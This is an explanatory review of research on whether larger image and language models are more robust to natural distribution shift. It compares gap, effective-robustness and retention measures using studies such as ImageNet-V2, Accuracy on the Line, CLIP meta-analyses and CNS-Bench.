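# Does a larger model alone become more robust to natural distribution shift?

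## The question and how robustness is measured

Machine-learning models learn from one set of examples and are then used on others. A *natural distribution shift* is a difference between the two sets that arises in the world, such as photographs from new places, text from new sources, later dates, or a different style. The term excludes artificial noise and deliberate attacks. Models usually lose accuracy under natural distribution shift. For instance, a model that finds tumors in tissue slides from one hospital may do badly on slides from another.

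Larger models often lose less accuracy under natural distribution shift. Model size means the number of trainable parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts, and engineers increase it by making a network wider, deeper or both. But larger models are usually trained on more data too, and often on a different kind of data. If a large model then handles unfamiliar data better, the cause could be its size, its training data or some combination. Several research groups have tried to separate these effects in vision and in language, and they disagree partly because they measured different things.

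### Two cases of shift

ImageNet is a collection of labeled photographs in a thousand classes, and for years it was the standard test for image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test set, ImageNet-V2, by repeating the original collection process as closely as they could. They took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in a similar period, had crowd workers pick out the ones that showed the named object, and kept ten per class. Although the task was the same, accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points across the models they tried. ResNet-152, a widely used network with 152 layers, fell from 78.3% to 67.0%.

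The size of that drop depends heavily on how researchers select the images. Recht and colleagues recorded each image's selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who accepted it as an example of its class, and matched the new test set to the original on this measure. When they instead kept only the images that workers chose most often, the same models scored about 2 points higher than on the original test.

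Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found a flaw in the matching. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so every selection frequency was a noisy estimate, and the raw Flickr pool probably held many more doubtful pictures than ImageNet did. A Flickr picture with a measured selection frequency of 75% was therefore more likely to have reached it by luck than an ImageNet picture with the same frequency. Using 40 workers per image, they measured average selection frequencies of 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that only 3.6 (±1.5) points of the original 11.7-point accuracy drop remained unexplained.

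So a good part of the ImageNet-V2 drop probably comes from harder pictures. That undermines claims about the absolute size of the drop, but it matters less when comparing a small model with a large one, since both are tested on the same pictures.

The evidence from text is cleaner. In the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), a model reads a Wikipedia passage and a question, then marks the words in the passage that answer it. For *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers write new questions by the same procedure for fresh Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. They scored over 100 existing models by F1, which measures word overlap between a model's answer and the reference answers, with a maximum of 100. Scores hardly changed on the fresh Wikipedia articles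 but fell by an average of 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews, so the procedure itself doesn't explain the drops. BERT-Large, a language model from Google, fell from 92.7 on the original test to 80.8 on Amazon reviews. The researchers also answered about a thousand questions per test set, and their average fell only from 95.1 to 92.1, so difficulty for a human reader explains little of the drop in the models' scores.

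### What size might do

Suppose a small and a large model are trained on exactly the same data. The large model might be more robust, meaning that it keeps more of its accuracy under shift than expected from its score on familiar data. It might instead score higher on both familiar and shifted data without being more robust. In that case, a small model would do equally well under shift if some other improvement raised it to the same score on familiar data. The extra capacity might also do harm by letting the model rely more on *spurious features*, which are cues that correlate with the label in the training data but don't determine it.

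In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) distinguish two ways a model can fail under distribution shift. The first is relying on a bias in the training data. If 90% of the cats in the training photographs are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, a classifier can label most of them correctly from the background alone. It then fails when the proportions are reversed, even though no photograph contains anything new. The second is poor extrapolation, as when a model trained only on daytime photographs is given one taken at night.

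The distinction matters because the two failures may respond differently to model size. A model that relies on the background can still have high average accuracy, so researchers who study spurious features often report *worst-group error*, the highest error in any group defined by both label and cue (such as cats outdoors).

### Gap, trend and effective robustness

Two accuracies enter every measure. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on test data drawn like the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on test data from the shifted source. The plainest thing to do with them is to subtract. The result is the *robustness gap*, in percentage points:

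gap = ID accuracy − OOD accuracy

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use two imaginary models to show why the gap can mislead. Model A scores 80% on the familiar test and 75% on the shifted one. Model B scores 90% and 76%. B does better on both tests, but its gap is 14 points, compared with 5 for A. Whether B is less robust depends on what shifted accuracy we should expect from a model that scores 90% on the familiar test, and we can't determine that from one model's results.

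A large collection of models can. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, train many models on the same distribution with different architectures, settings and training-set sizes, test each one on both familiar and shifted data, and plot the one accuracy against the other. For many shifts the points lie close to a single curve, the *accuracy trend*. The curve becomes nearly a straight line after a change of scale on both axes. One such scale is the logit,

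logit(x) = ln( x / (1 − x) ),

which is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The other common choice is the probit, Φ⁻¹(x), the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and it behaves much the same. Both stretch the ends of the scale. That suits accuracies, because a step from 98% to 99% halves the errors while a step from 50% to 51% barely touches them.

Researchers fit a slope w and an intercept b to ordinary models, those without any special treatment for robustness. For a model with ID accuracy x, the trend then predicts an OOD accuracy of

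β(x) = expit( w · logit(x) + b ),

where expit undoes the logit. *Effective robustness*, which Taori and colleagues introduced, is whatever a model f achieves beyond that prediction:

ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β( ID accuracy of f )

A model on the trend has ρ = 0, whatever the size of its accuracy gap. Taori and colleagues also use a cruder quantity, relative robustness, which is the OOD accuracy of a changed model minus that of the original. They include it because a model can gain effective robustness while getting worse on both tests. If the change is an increase in size, relative robustness is the OOD accuracy that the larger model adds.

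Nobody has fully explained why the line should be straight. Recht and colleagues offer a toy model, with the warning that it should not pass for the true explanation. Give every image a difficulty d, normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ². Give every classifier a single number s for its skill, and let it get an image right with probability Φ(s − d). Averaging over the images yields an accuracy of

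Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

The probit transform leaves only the fraction in the brackets, which is linear in s. On this scale, accuracy on one test set is therefore a linear function of accuracy on any other. The slope depends on how widely difficulty varies in each set, and the offset depends mostly on how much harder the new set is.

In this toy world, extra parameters can only add skill, so a larger model moves up along the line. To get off the line, a model has to be better at the shifted images in particular, which can't be represented by a single number for skill.

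Measuring effective robustness requires a trend between ID and OOD accuracy, and some shifts have none. On tissue slides from an unseen hospital, Miller and colleagues found in *Accuracy on the Line* that models with 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% OOD. Effective robustness has no clear meaning here, so one has to use OOD accuracy itself. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data together with nuisance features can even make OOD accuracy fall as ID accuracy rises.

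Researchers often have no accuracies to plot for language models in training, so they use loss instead. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss falls as it gives the correct token a higher probability. In place of the accuracy trend, researchers plot a *loss-to-loss curve*, which relates loss on one dataset to loss on another across many checkpoints (saved stages of training). If small and large models share one curve, changing a model's size moves it along the curve without changing the relation between the two losses.

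### One set of models, several verdicts

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a small, a medium and a large model learned from the same data, and that all three lie exactly on the trend

logit(OOD) = logit(ID) − 0.6.

The shift then multiplies every model's odds of a correct answer by e^(−0.6), about 0.55. The small model has an ID accuracy of 70%, so its odds are 0.7/0.3 = 2.33. Under shift they fall to 1.28, and odds of 1.28 correspond to an accuracy of 56.2%. (An offset of 0.6 is realistic. ResNet-152's fall on ImageNet-V2 comes to about 0.58 on the same scale.)

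| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Gap (points) | OOD error ÷ ID error | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 70% | 56.2% | 13.8 | 1.46 | 0 |
| Medium | 80% | 68.7% | 11.3 | 1.56 | 0 |
| Large | 90% | 83.2% | 6.8 | 1.68 | 0 |

The gap would halve, from 13.8 to 6.8 points, and researchers who report it could fairly write that larger models are more robust. But effective robustness would be zero in all three cases, so researchers who use that measure would write that size has no effect on robustness.

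Correct calculations can also support different conclusions about robustness, depending on whether they use accuracy or errors. Between the small and medium models, OOD accuracy rises by 12.6 points and ID accuracy by 10, which suggests that the larger model helps more under shift. Over the same step, OOD errors fall by 29% and ID errors by 33%, which suggests that it helps less. The large model could even be called more fragile than the small one, since the shift multiplies the large model's errors by 1.68 and the small model's by 1.46.

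The gap can also widen as ID accuracy rises. On this trend, a model with 20% ID accuracy reaches 12.1% OOD, a gap of 7.9 points, while one with 50% reaches 35.4%, a gap of 14.6. On a hard task where every model starts with low accuracy, larger models would seem less robust by this measure.

Recht and colleagues fitted a line to models' plain accuracies on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 and got a slope of 1.11, so each point gained on the original test set went with slightly more than a point on the new one. They concluded that "model robustness improves with increasing accuracy". Taori and colleagues instead treat the same kind of line as a baseline and count a model as more robust only if it lies above the line.

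The choice of scale matters even more in the question-answering study by Miller and colleagues. On Amazon reviews, the F1 score of BiDAF, an older system, falls by 21.0 points (from 77.2 to 56.2), while BERT-Large's falls by 11.9. Measured by the gap, BERT-Large is nearly twice as robust. On the logit scale, however, BERT-Large falls slightly more than BiDAF, by 1.10 compared with 0.97. This calculation is rough because F1 is not strictly an accuracy, but it shows how much of a shrinking gap can come from the scale alone.

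A model with effective robustness would have OOD accuracy above the trend. In the invented example, a large model with 90% ID and 86% OOD accuracy would be 2.8 points above it. One with 90% ID and 81% OOD accuracy would be 2.2 points below the trend, even though its gap of 9 points is smaller than the small model's 13.8. A large model that relied more on spurious features could easily produce that second pair of accuracies, and anyone looking only at the gap would conclude that it was more robust than the small model.

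The right measure depends on the purpose. Someone choosing a model to use should mostly care about OOD accuracy, where the large model in the table is 27 points better, whether or not that counts as robustness. Effective robustness answers the narrower question of whether size helps under shift more than other ways of raising ID accuracy would.

### Which test counts as familiar

Measuring effective robustness requires an ID accuracy, which is hard to define for modern models. Most of them go through *pretraining*, a first round of training on a large, general dataset, before anyone applies them to a particular task. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish several ways to apply a pretrained model to a task. Full *fine-tuning* trains the entire model on examples of the task, while linear probing trains only the final layer on them.

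*Zero-shot* use involves no further training, and the user specifies the task in words. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with their captions, classifies photographs this way. Someone writes a short caption for each class, and the model picks the one that best fits the photograph. A CLIP model does not need to have trained on ImageNet's labeled examples, so its ImageNet accuracy is not ID accuracy in the original sense.

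Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, show that the choice of unshifted test can change which models look more robust. They trained CLIP models on YFCC-15M, a dataset of captioned pictures, and compared them with models trained on ImageNet, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test. With ImageNet accuracy on the horizontal axis, the line for the YFCC models was mostly above the line for the ImageNet models, so training on YFCC seemed to improve robustness. When they replaced ImageNet accuracy with accuracy on a held-out YFCC test, the line for the ImageNet models was mostly higher.

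The models and the shifted test were the same both times, but the group whose training data did not match the "ID" test changed. A model scores relatively low on a mismatched ID test, so the trend predicts low accuracy for it under shift, and an ordinary OOD accuracy then looks like extra robustness.

Their remedy is to predict OOD accuracy from both familiar tests at once. With accuracies x and y on the two, the baseline becomes

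β(x, y) = expit( w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b ),

a plane in place of a line, and effective robustness is the height above the plane. The improvement in fit can be dramatic. Shi and colleagues also compared ImageNet models with models trained on LAION, another captioned dataset, and tested them on ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, cartoons, sculptures and the like. ImageNet accuracy alone accounted for about 22% of the variation in OOD accuracy (R² = 0.216). The two ID accuracies together accounted for 98%. Averaged over four shifted test sets, the effective robustness of the LAION models went from 5.96 points to zero, and that of the YFCC models from 2.59 to 0.77.

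A LAION model recognizes more cartoons than an ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy, and that advantage is useful to someone who needs cartoons recognized, even if a second test predicted it. Shi and colleagues show only that the advantage comes with the training data and already appears in accuracy on that data, so there is little sign that the model also has a special resistance to shift.

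The plane also fits less well for models that weren't used to fit it. LAION models trained by other researchers scored about 7.5 points above it on ImageNet-R, though they scored 39.8 points above the single-test line. The method requires knowing all the data each model was trained on, which rules out many commercial systems. Shi and colleagues add that nobody can be sure a "shifted" test set is still shifted for a model pretrained on a very large dataset.

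When studying the effect of size, a trend based on one in-distribution (ID) test is safest if all the models share their training data. If the larger models were also trained on other data, their distance from the trend mixes an effect of size with an artifact of the test.

A robustness result applies to a particular shift, so the choice of shifted test matters too. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared 55 pretrained models, fine-tuned on ImageNet, with a trend from models trained only on ImageNet. None was more than 1.80 points above the trend on ImageNet-V2, yet some gained substantially on a test set of sketches.

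### What "size alone" requires

The largest of those 55 models had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion image-text pairs. Attributing any robustness in such a model to its size requires a comparison that holds the data constant.

A fair test of size alone would train small and large models on the same examples with the same objective (the quantity that training minimizes), then score them the same way on the same test sets. Any fine-tuning before evaluation would also follow the same procedure. Using the same examples keeps pretraining data volume fixed, meaning the number of distinct examples or tokens in the dataset. This differs from the number of training steps, since training can pass over a small dataset many times.

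The experimenter must still decide how long to train each model. A step is one update of the parameters on one batch of examples. If she fixes the number of steps and the batch size, every model trains on the same examples equally often, but a model ten times as large uses roughly ten times the computation. If she fixes the computation, the larger model gets about a tenth of the steps. It then trains on fewer examples, or on the same examples fewer times, so the models differ in training data as well as size.

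Fixing the number of training steps is suited to testing what extra parameters add when the data are given, while fixing the computation is more useful to a developer with a budget. The two methods can give different answers because a large model that stops training early to stay within the compute budget may have lower in-distribution (ID) accuracy than a small one that has finished learning. The gap between accuracy on familiar and shifted data will then differ too.

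The disagreement matters less for effective robustness, at least where a single trend holds. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Miller and colleagues found that changing model size, training time or the number of training examples moved models along the same line. There, the two designs would give different gaps, but both would give an effective robustness close to zero. If size does raise models above the line, the choice between fixed steps and fixed computation could affect how far.

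Another design compares the OOD accuracies of a small and a large model with equal ID accuracy, without fitting a trend. The experimenter may need to stop training the large model early to match the ID accuracies, which has the drawback that the two models have then had different amounts of training.

Tuning also complicates the comparison. A learning rate that suits a small network may suit a large one badly, so identical settings can put one model at a disadvantage, while tuning each size separately changes more than the size. When Miller and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on photographs from wildlife cameras, the strength of weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, seemed to alter the relation between ID and OOD accuracy. An experimenter who retunes weight decay for every model size could mistake that effect for one of size.

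## Comparisons of published image classifiers

Training many networks of different sizes on identical data is expensive. Researchers can instead collect hundreds of published classifiers and run them all on the same familiar and shifted tests. Much of the early evidence on robustness came from such collections. But the models were not built to differ only in size, and a larger one is often also newer, with a different architecture, a better training recipe or more data.

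### One trend for many models

In 2020, Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions, including seven natural distribution shifts. They fitted the trend between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift using 78 standard models, which were trained on ImageNet's usual training set without any method meant to improve robustness. Among these models, ImageNet accuracy explained almost all the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-V2 (r² = 1.00 after rounding), 95% on ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes, and 95% and 83% on two sets of video frames.

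Such a tight line is evidence against a large effect of size, even though the models also differ in other ways. AlexNet, from 2012, and ResNet-152, from 2015, each have about 60 million parameters. ResNet-152 is more than 20 points more accurate on ImageNet, yet one line describes both. A model's place on the line clearly depends on much more than its parameter count, and once we know its ImageNet accuracy, size can explain little more about its accuracy under distribution shift. Some other property of large models could be masking an effect of size, but it would have to cancel that effect almost exactly.

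Most of the accurate models above the line had trained on more data, and they were only slightly above it. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 had 2.1 points of effective robustness, and several models trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from an internal Google dataset was 0.23 points below the line. EfficientNet-L2, one of the largest networks in the collection, used the same 300 million images and a method in which a model learns from another model's labels. Its accuracy dropped 7.5 points on ImageNet-V2 instead of the expected 8.6, which put it 1.1 points above the line. This result doesn't show how much the model's size, the images and the training method each contributed.

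Taori and colleagues also varied only the data, training models on random fractions of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second of the images, and on subsets with fewer classes. Accuracy fell, but the models stayed on the line. More photographs of the same kind therefore seem to work like any other way of raising ID accuracy, and the gains from the bigger datasets may have come from the variety of their pictures. Taori and colleagues left open the possibility that extra data improve robustness only once a dataset is larger than ImageNet.

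ImageNet-A, one of the tests, shows how easily a shifted test set can create an apparent benefit of size. It contains only web photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it. Above that level, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet is associated with a gain of at least 8 percentage points on ImageNet-A. A ResNet-152 would score much higher than a ResNet-34 on these photographs, but much of the difference would come from the choice of ResNet-50 as the filter.

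A year later, in *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and extended the result to other tasks. Across 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, ID accuracy accounted for over 99% of the variation in accuracy on two newly collected versions of the test set. For satellite photographs from later years, the figure was 98%. Classical non-neural methods, such as nearest-neighbor classifiers, followed the same linear trends.

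They also tested the effect of size more directly. On CIFAR-10, they had found that changing a model's size only moves it along the line, and they found the same for several other shifts, including the satellite photographs. They then conjectured that, for shifts such as ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, any model that ordinary training produces from the ID data alone will have an OOD accuracy within 1 point of a fixed function of its ID accuracy. If this is right, size can matter on those shifts only by raising ID accuracy.

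The conjecture does not cover shifts without a clear linear trend. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, ID accuracy explained only 54% of the variation among models trained from scratch. Tissue slides from an unseen hospital showed no usable trend, even when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't strengthen the relation either. Heavy data augmentation, which alters the training pictures at random, reduced the scatter but didn't remove it. On shifts like these, a larger model could be much more or much less robust than a small one with the same ID accuracy, and the trend cannot be used to predict which.

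Both studies cover models from before about 2021, nearly all of which were trained or fine-tuned on the dataset that supplied the in-distribution test. CLIP and its successors soon scored far above the ImageNet line on several shifts, and later work on noisy labels showed that the line can even slope downward, with more accurate in-distribution models doing worse under shift. The finding that robustness follows accuracy has held up only for models that share their training data, and only on certain shifts.

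### A larger network on paintings and toys

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, found that larger models can improve robustness to real-world shifts, "contrary to claims in prior work". Their evidence on size comes largely from ImageNet-R, which they built from 30,000 paintings, toys, pieces of embroidery and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. The shift is large because ImageNet's annotators had instructions to accept only photographs.

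The comparison is fairer than most because ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 belong to the same family and were trained on the same images. The accuracies in this table are 100% minus the error rates that Hendrycks and colleagues report. The familiar test is ImageNet restricted to the same 200 classes.

| Model | ID accuracy | ImageNet-R accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.1% | 36.1% | 56.0 |
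| ResNet-152 | 93.2% | 41.3% | 51.9 |
| ResNet-50, added attention modules | 93.0% | 36.8% | 56.2 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on 10 times the labeled data | 93.0% | 37.2% | 55.8 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 92.9% | 41.1% | 51.8 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0% | 46.8% | 45.2 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 74.9% | 31.4% | 43.5 |

Hendrycks and colleagues note that the larger model has the smaller gap. A smaller gap doesn't by itself show greater robustness, because the model with the smallest gap in the table, the ResNet-50 with adversarial training (training on pictures altered to fool it), is the worst on both tests. A better measure is whether ResNet-152 does better on renditions than its ID accuracy would predict.

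On the logit scale, ResNet-152 leads ResNet-50 by 0.16 on the in-distribution test and by 0.22 on the renditions test. ResNet-152 would lie on the accuracy trend if the trend's slope were about 1.35, and would have 1.4 percentage points of effective robustness if the slope were 1. The comparison is therefore consistent with either no robustness benefit beyond the trend or a small one.

Two of the other ResNet-50s provide stronger evidence that size helps. Their ID accuracies are within 0.2 points of ResNet-152's, but they score about 4 points lower on renditions. However, a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which randomly combines simple distortions of the training pictures, scores almost the same on renditions as ResNet-152 despite having fewer layers. A ResNet-50 trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment, which distorts pictures by disturbing the inside of an image-processing network, scores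 5.5 points higher than ResNet-152.

Hendrycks and colleagues report that ResNet-152 is 5.2 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on renditions, and this difference is well supported. It is much less certain that ResNet-152 also lies above the trend, because the two networks' ID accuracies are so close. They differ by 1.1 points, and the ID test has only 10,000 images, so an accuracy near 93% has a margin of error of about half a point. Hendrycks and colleagues found no method that helped consistently across all their new datasets.

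### Retention in CLIP and SEER

By 2022 the collections included many models that had learned from captioned pictures. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, asked what the most robust of more than two hundred classifiers had in common. They measured the share of its ImageNet accuracy that a model keeps, on average, over five shifted tests:

retention = average OOD accuracy ÷ ImageNet accuracy

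The tests were ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and a set of sketches. A model counted as robust if it retained at least 90% and scored at least 75% on ImageNet.

Three models qualified as robust: CLIP ViT-L/14 and two similar systems from Google, ALIGN and BASIC. All three had learned to match pictures with captions, used about 400 million or more training examples, had a high-capacity network, and trained long enough to reach high accuracy. Feuer and colleagues found no robust model that lacked any of these four properties.

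That is weak evidence that each property is necessary. The definition of a robust model already requires high accuracy, so a small network that can't reach 75% on ImageNet doesn't qualify, however little accuracy it loses under shift. The three robust models all have the other three properties, so the list can't show which of those properties made them robust.

The collection shows that capacity alone isn't sufficient. SEER, a Meta model with about 10 billion parameters, was trained on around a billion images without using captions. It scored 85.8% on ImageNet but retained only 67.8% of that accuracy under shift. CLIP ViT-L/14, which is far smaller, scored 75.5% and retained 93.8%. These figures imply that CLIP averaged about 71% on the shifted tests and SEER about 58%, so the smaller model also had higher absolute accuracy. (Feuer and colleagues took SEER's scores from published results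 and ran CLIP themselves, so the two averages may not cover exactly the same tests.) Another model trained on captioned images also used a ViT-L network, but it had only 15 million image-caption pairs and retained less than 60%.

A comparison within CLIP looks more favorable to size, because OpenAI trained all its CLIP models on the same 400 million pairs.

| CLIP model | ImageNet accuracy | Retention |
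|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.8% | 70.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | 63.3% | 76.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.5% | 93.8% |

Retention would rise here even if size did nothing for robustness. Suppose that a shift multiplies every model's odds of a correct answer by the same factor k, smaller than 1, so that all models lie on a trend with slope 1. A model with ID accuracy x then retains

retention = k / (1 − (1 − k)x).

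This expression rises with x, from k at near-zero accuracy to 1 at perfect accuracy. In the invented example of three models on one trend, where k is 0.55, the small model retains 80% and the large one 92%, although neither has any effective robustness. Retention therefore improves with ID accuracy, much as the gap does.

A trend with slope 1 accounts for 9 of the 23 points of CLIP's increase. The ResNet-50's figures give k ≈ 0.49, and with that value a model scoring 75.5% on ImageNet should retain about 80%. ViT-L/14 retains 93.8%, so something else must account for the other 14 points.

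The three CLIP models could be following a steeper trend. On the logit scale, they lie almost exactly on a line with a slope of about 1.65. If that line holds for CLIP models in general, size has only moved them along it. But the same three points would appear if larger CLIP models were more robust than small ones at equal ImageNet accuracy, because an advantage that grows with size steepens a line drawn through models of different sizes. Separating the two explanations would require CLIP models of one size with a range of ImageNet accuracies, which these three models don't provide.

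The models also differ in more than parameter count. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture, while the two ViTs are transformers, which cut the picture into patches and relate every patch to every other. ViT-L/14 also uses much smaller patches than ViT-B/32 and took far more computation to train. One of the five tests, ImageNet-A, consists of images that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Accuracy on it rose from 23% for the CLIP ResNet-50 to 71% for ViT-L/14. Without ImageNet-A, retention would rise from 79% for the CLIP ResNet-50 to 95% for ViT-L/14, a smaller but still substantial increase.

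The figure for ViT-L/14 is a little uncertain. On some tests, Feuer and colleagues measured scores for this model that differed from OpenAI's by as much as 6%. Feuer and colleagues also report a retention of 93.8% in their main results, but calculating it from their raw accuracies gives about 95%, which is slightly higher.

### New kinds of picture and biased training data

CLIP classified these pictures zero-shot, so ImageNet was not strictly a familiar test for it. Fine-tuning a model on ImageNet brings it closer to the ordinary case. In 2024, Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared 55 pretrained models fine-tuned this way with a trend fitted to 78 models trained from scratch. Size, pretraining data and pretraining method together added at most 1.80 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, although some of the same models were far above the trend on ImageNet Sketch, a set of drawings.

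Their explanation is that pretraining helps a model extrapolate to kinds of input missing from the ID data, and does little about biases within that data. They derive this from a simple classifier, logistic regression, which multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that the training inputs vary only in some directions, which together form a subspace W. Training changes the weights by adding multiples of the training inputs, so every change lies inside W. The weights therefore end at

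final weights = w* + (the part of the starting weights perpendicular to W),

where w* depends only on the training data. For an input inside W, the second term contributes nothing, and the starting weights make no difference to the prediction. For an input outside W, such as a night photograph when all the training photographs show daylight, the second term can matter. Pretraining enters only through the starting weights. It can therefore help with the night photograph, but it can't stop the classifier from using a misleading background that the training data reward.

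Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet in four ways. In two of the shifts, the test pictures contained nothing new. One of these gave half of the training pictures a color tint specific to their class, then made all the tints random at test time. The other changed how common the classes were. The remaining two shifts introduced unfamiliar test pictures, either with random tints that were absent in training or turned upside down. Pretrained models had almost no effective robustness on the first two shifts and a significant amount on the last two.

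Natural shifts usually mix both kinds of failure. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to tell ImageNet pictures from shifted ones, and used it to split each shifted test set into pictures that looked like ImageNet and pictures that didn't. On ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R, pretrained models gained much more on the unfamiliar-looking pictures. On ImageNet-V2, they gained little on either part, which makes sense if that test set is mainly harder rather than different in kind.

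Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested the classification of hair color in photographs of celebrities. In the dataset, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a classifier can use gender as a cue. A CLIP model fine-tuned on the full dataset had little effective robustness, measured by accuracy on the worst-performing combination of gender and hair color. Fine-tuning the same model on just 64 pictures, half of them copies of the other half with the hair color changed, gave both high accuracy and high effective robustness. The model was the same size in both cases, so the difference in robustness came from the fine-tuning data.

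They conclude from these results that larger models and more pretraining data can't overcome dataset biases by themselves. The claim about pretraining is better supported than the claim about size, because the tint and hair-color experiments each used a network of a single size, ViT-B/32, and the 55 published models differ in size and pretraining data at the same time. The theory doesn't establish the claim about size either. It requires the training loss to have a minimum, and logistic loss has none when a classifier can separate the training examples perfectly, since scaling up the weights then keeps lowering the loss. The result therefore excludes classifiers large enough to fit every training example, where an effect of extra capacity on misleading cues would be especially interesting.

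### Removing ID accuracy from the comparison

*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 classifiers on generated images of 100 ImageNet classes. It applied 14 changes to the images at gradually increasing strength, eight of style (such as cartoon or tattoo) and six of weather (such as snow or fog). Generated images aren't strictly a natural distribution shift, but fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on them raised its accuracy on ImageNet-R from 27% to 38%.

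The collection includes five sizes of DeiT3, a vision transformer with a modern training recipe, all trained only on ImageNet. The *relative corruption error* in this table is the error that the shifts add for a model divided by the error they add for AlexNet, so lower is better.

| DeiT3 size | Relative corruption error | Accuracy, no shift | Accuracy, strongest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.747 | 92% | 77% |
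| Medium | 0.758 | 92% | 78% |
| Base | 0.610 | 91% | 79% |
| Large | 0.574 | 91% | 80% |
| Huge | 0.582 | 92% | 81% |

The larger models do better under shift. Dünkel and colleagues then asked whether higher ID accuracy explained this, using a partial correlation. It measures how closely two quantities go together once we subtract from each what a third quantity predicts:

r(size, OOD given ID) = [r(size, OOD) − r(size, ID) · r(OOD, ID)] / √[(1 − r(size, ID)²)(1 − r(OOD, ID)²)]

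The result for DeiT3 was −0.358. Larger models therefore tended to do slightly worse under shift than smaller models with the same ID accuracy. The researchers conclude that the improvement comes from higher ID accuracy, not from the additional parameters.

The minus sign is uncertain because the family has only five models, and testing them on many shifts and strengths doesn't add more. Size and ID accuracy also rise together within a family, which makes it hard to estimate the effect of one while holding the other fixed.

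The answer here also depends on which ID test is used, and there are two defensible choices. On generated pictures with no shift, all five models score 91% or 92%, while accuracy under the strongest shift rises with model size from 77% to 81%. If the unshifted pictures were the ID test, larger models would seem to be more robust. The calculation apparently used accuracy on ImageNet, where the five models' scores differ more, and this leads to the opposite answer.

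Other families in the same collection benefit less from size. ResNet-152 scores 73% under the strongest shift and ResNet-18 scores 72%, although ResNet-152 has several times as many parameters. The training recipe seems to matter more than size. An older Base-size ViT, also trained only on ImageNet, has a relative corruption error of 0.926, compared with 0.610 for the Base-size DeiT3. That difference is nearly twice the difference between the smallest and largest DeiT3 models.

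## Vision experiments that vary size and data separately

Some research groups have trained their own networks instead of collecting published classifiers, varying the size, the training images or the length of training separately. Their experiments cover fewer models than the collections do, but come much closer to a fair test of the effect of size.

### A grid of sizes, datasets and training lengths

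*On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Djolonga, Yung and colleagues, 2020) compared ResNet-50 with ResNet-101x3, a larger network of the same family. ResNet-101x3 has about twice as many layers, each three times as wide. Tripling the width multiplies the parameters in most layers by nine, because a layer connects all its input channels to all its output channels. Together with the extra depth, this gives ResNet-101x3 roughly fifteen times as many parameters as ResNet-50.

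They pretrained the networks on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. They used five amounts of data, from 1.28 million images (the size of the usual ImageNet training set) to 13 million, and five training lengths, from 113,000 steps to 1.1 million. They tried every combination, then repeated the experiment with images from JFT, an internal Google dataset. They then fine-tuned each network on ordinary ImageNet and measured its errors on test sets with distribution shift, including ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and two sets of video frames.

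The grid separates the number of distinct images from the number of training steps. Each step used 1,024 images, so a run of 113,000 steps used about 116 million, counting repeats. The number of passes over the data therefore varied enormously:

| Training steps | Passes over 1.28 million images | Passes over 13 million images |
|---|---|---|
| 113,000 | 90 | 9 |
| 457,000 | 360 | 36 |
| 1.1 million | 900 | 88 |

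Replacing ResNet-50 with ResNet-101x3, trained on the same images for the same number of steps, could remove 5% to 20% of the errors. Moving ResNet-101x3 from the smallest dataset and shortest training to the largest dataset and longest training removed 20% to 30% of its errors under shift. Both gains were smallest on YouTube-BB, one of the video sets.

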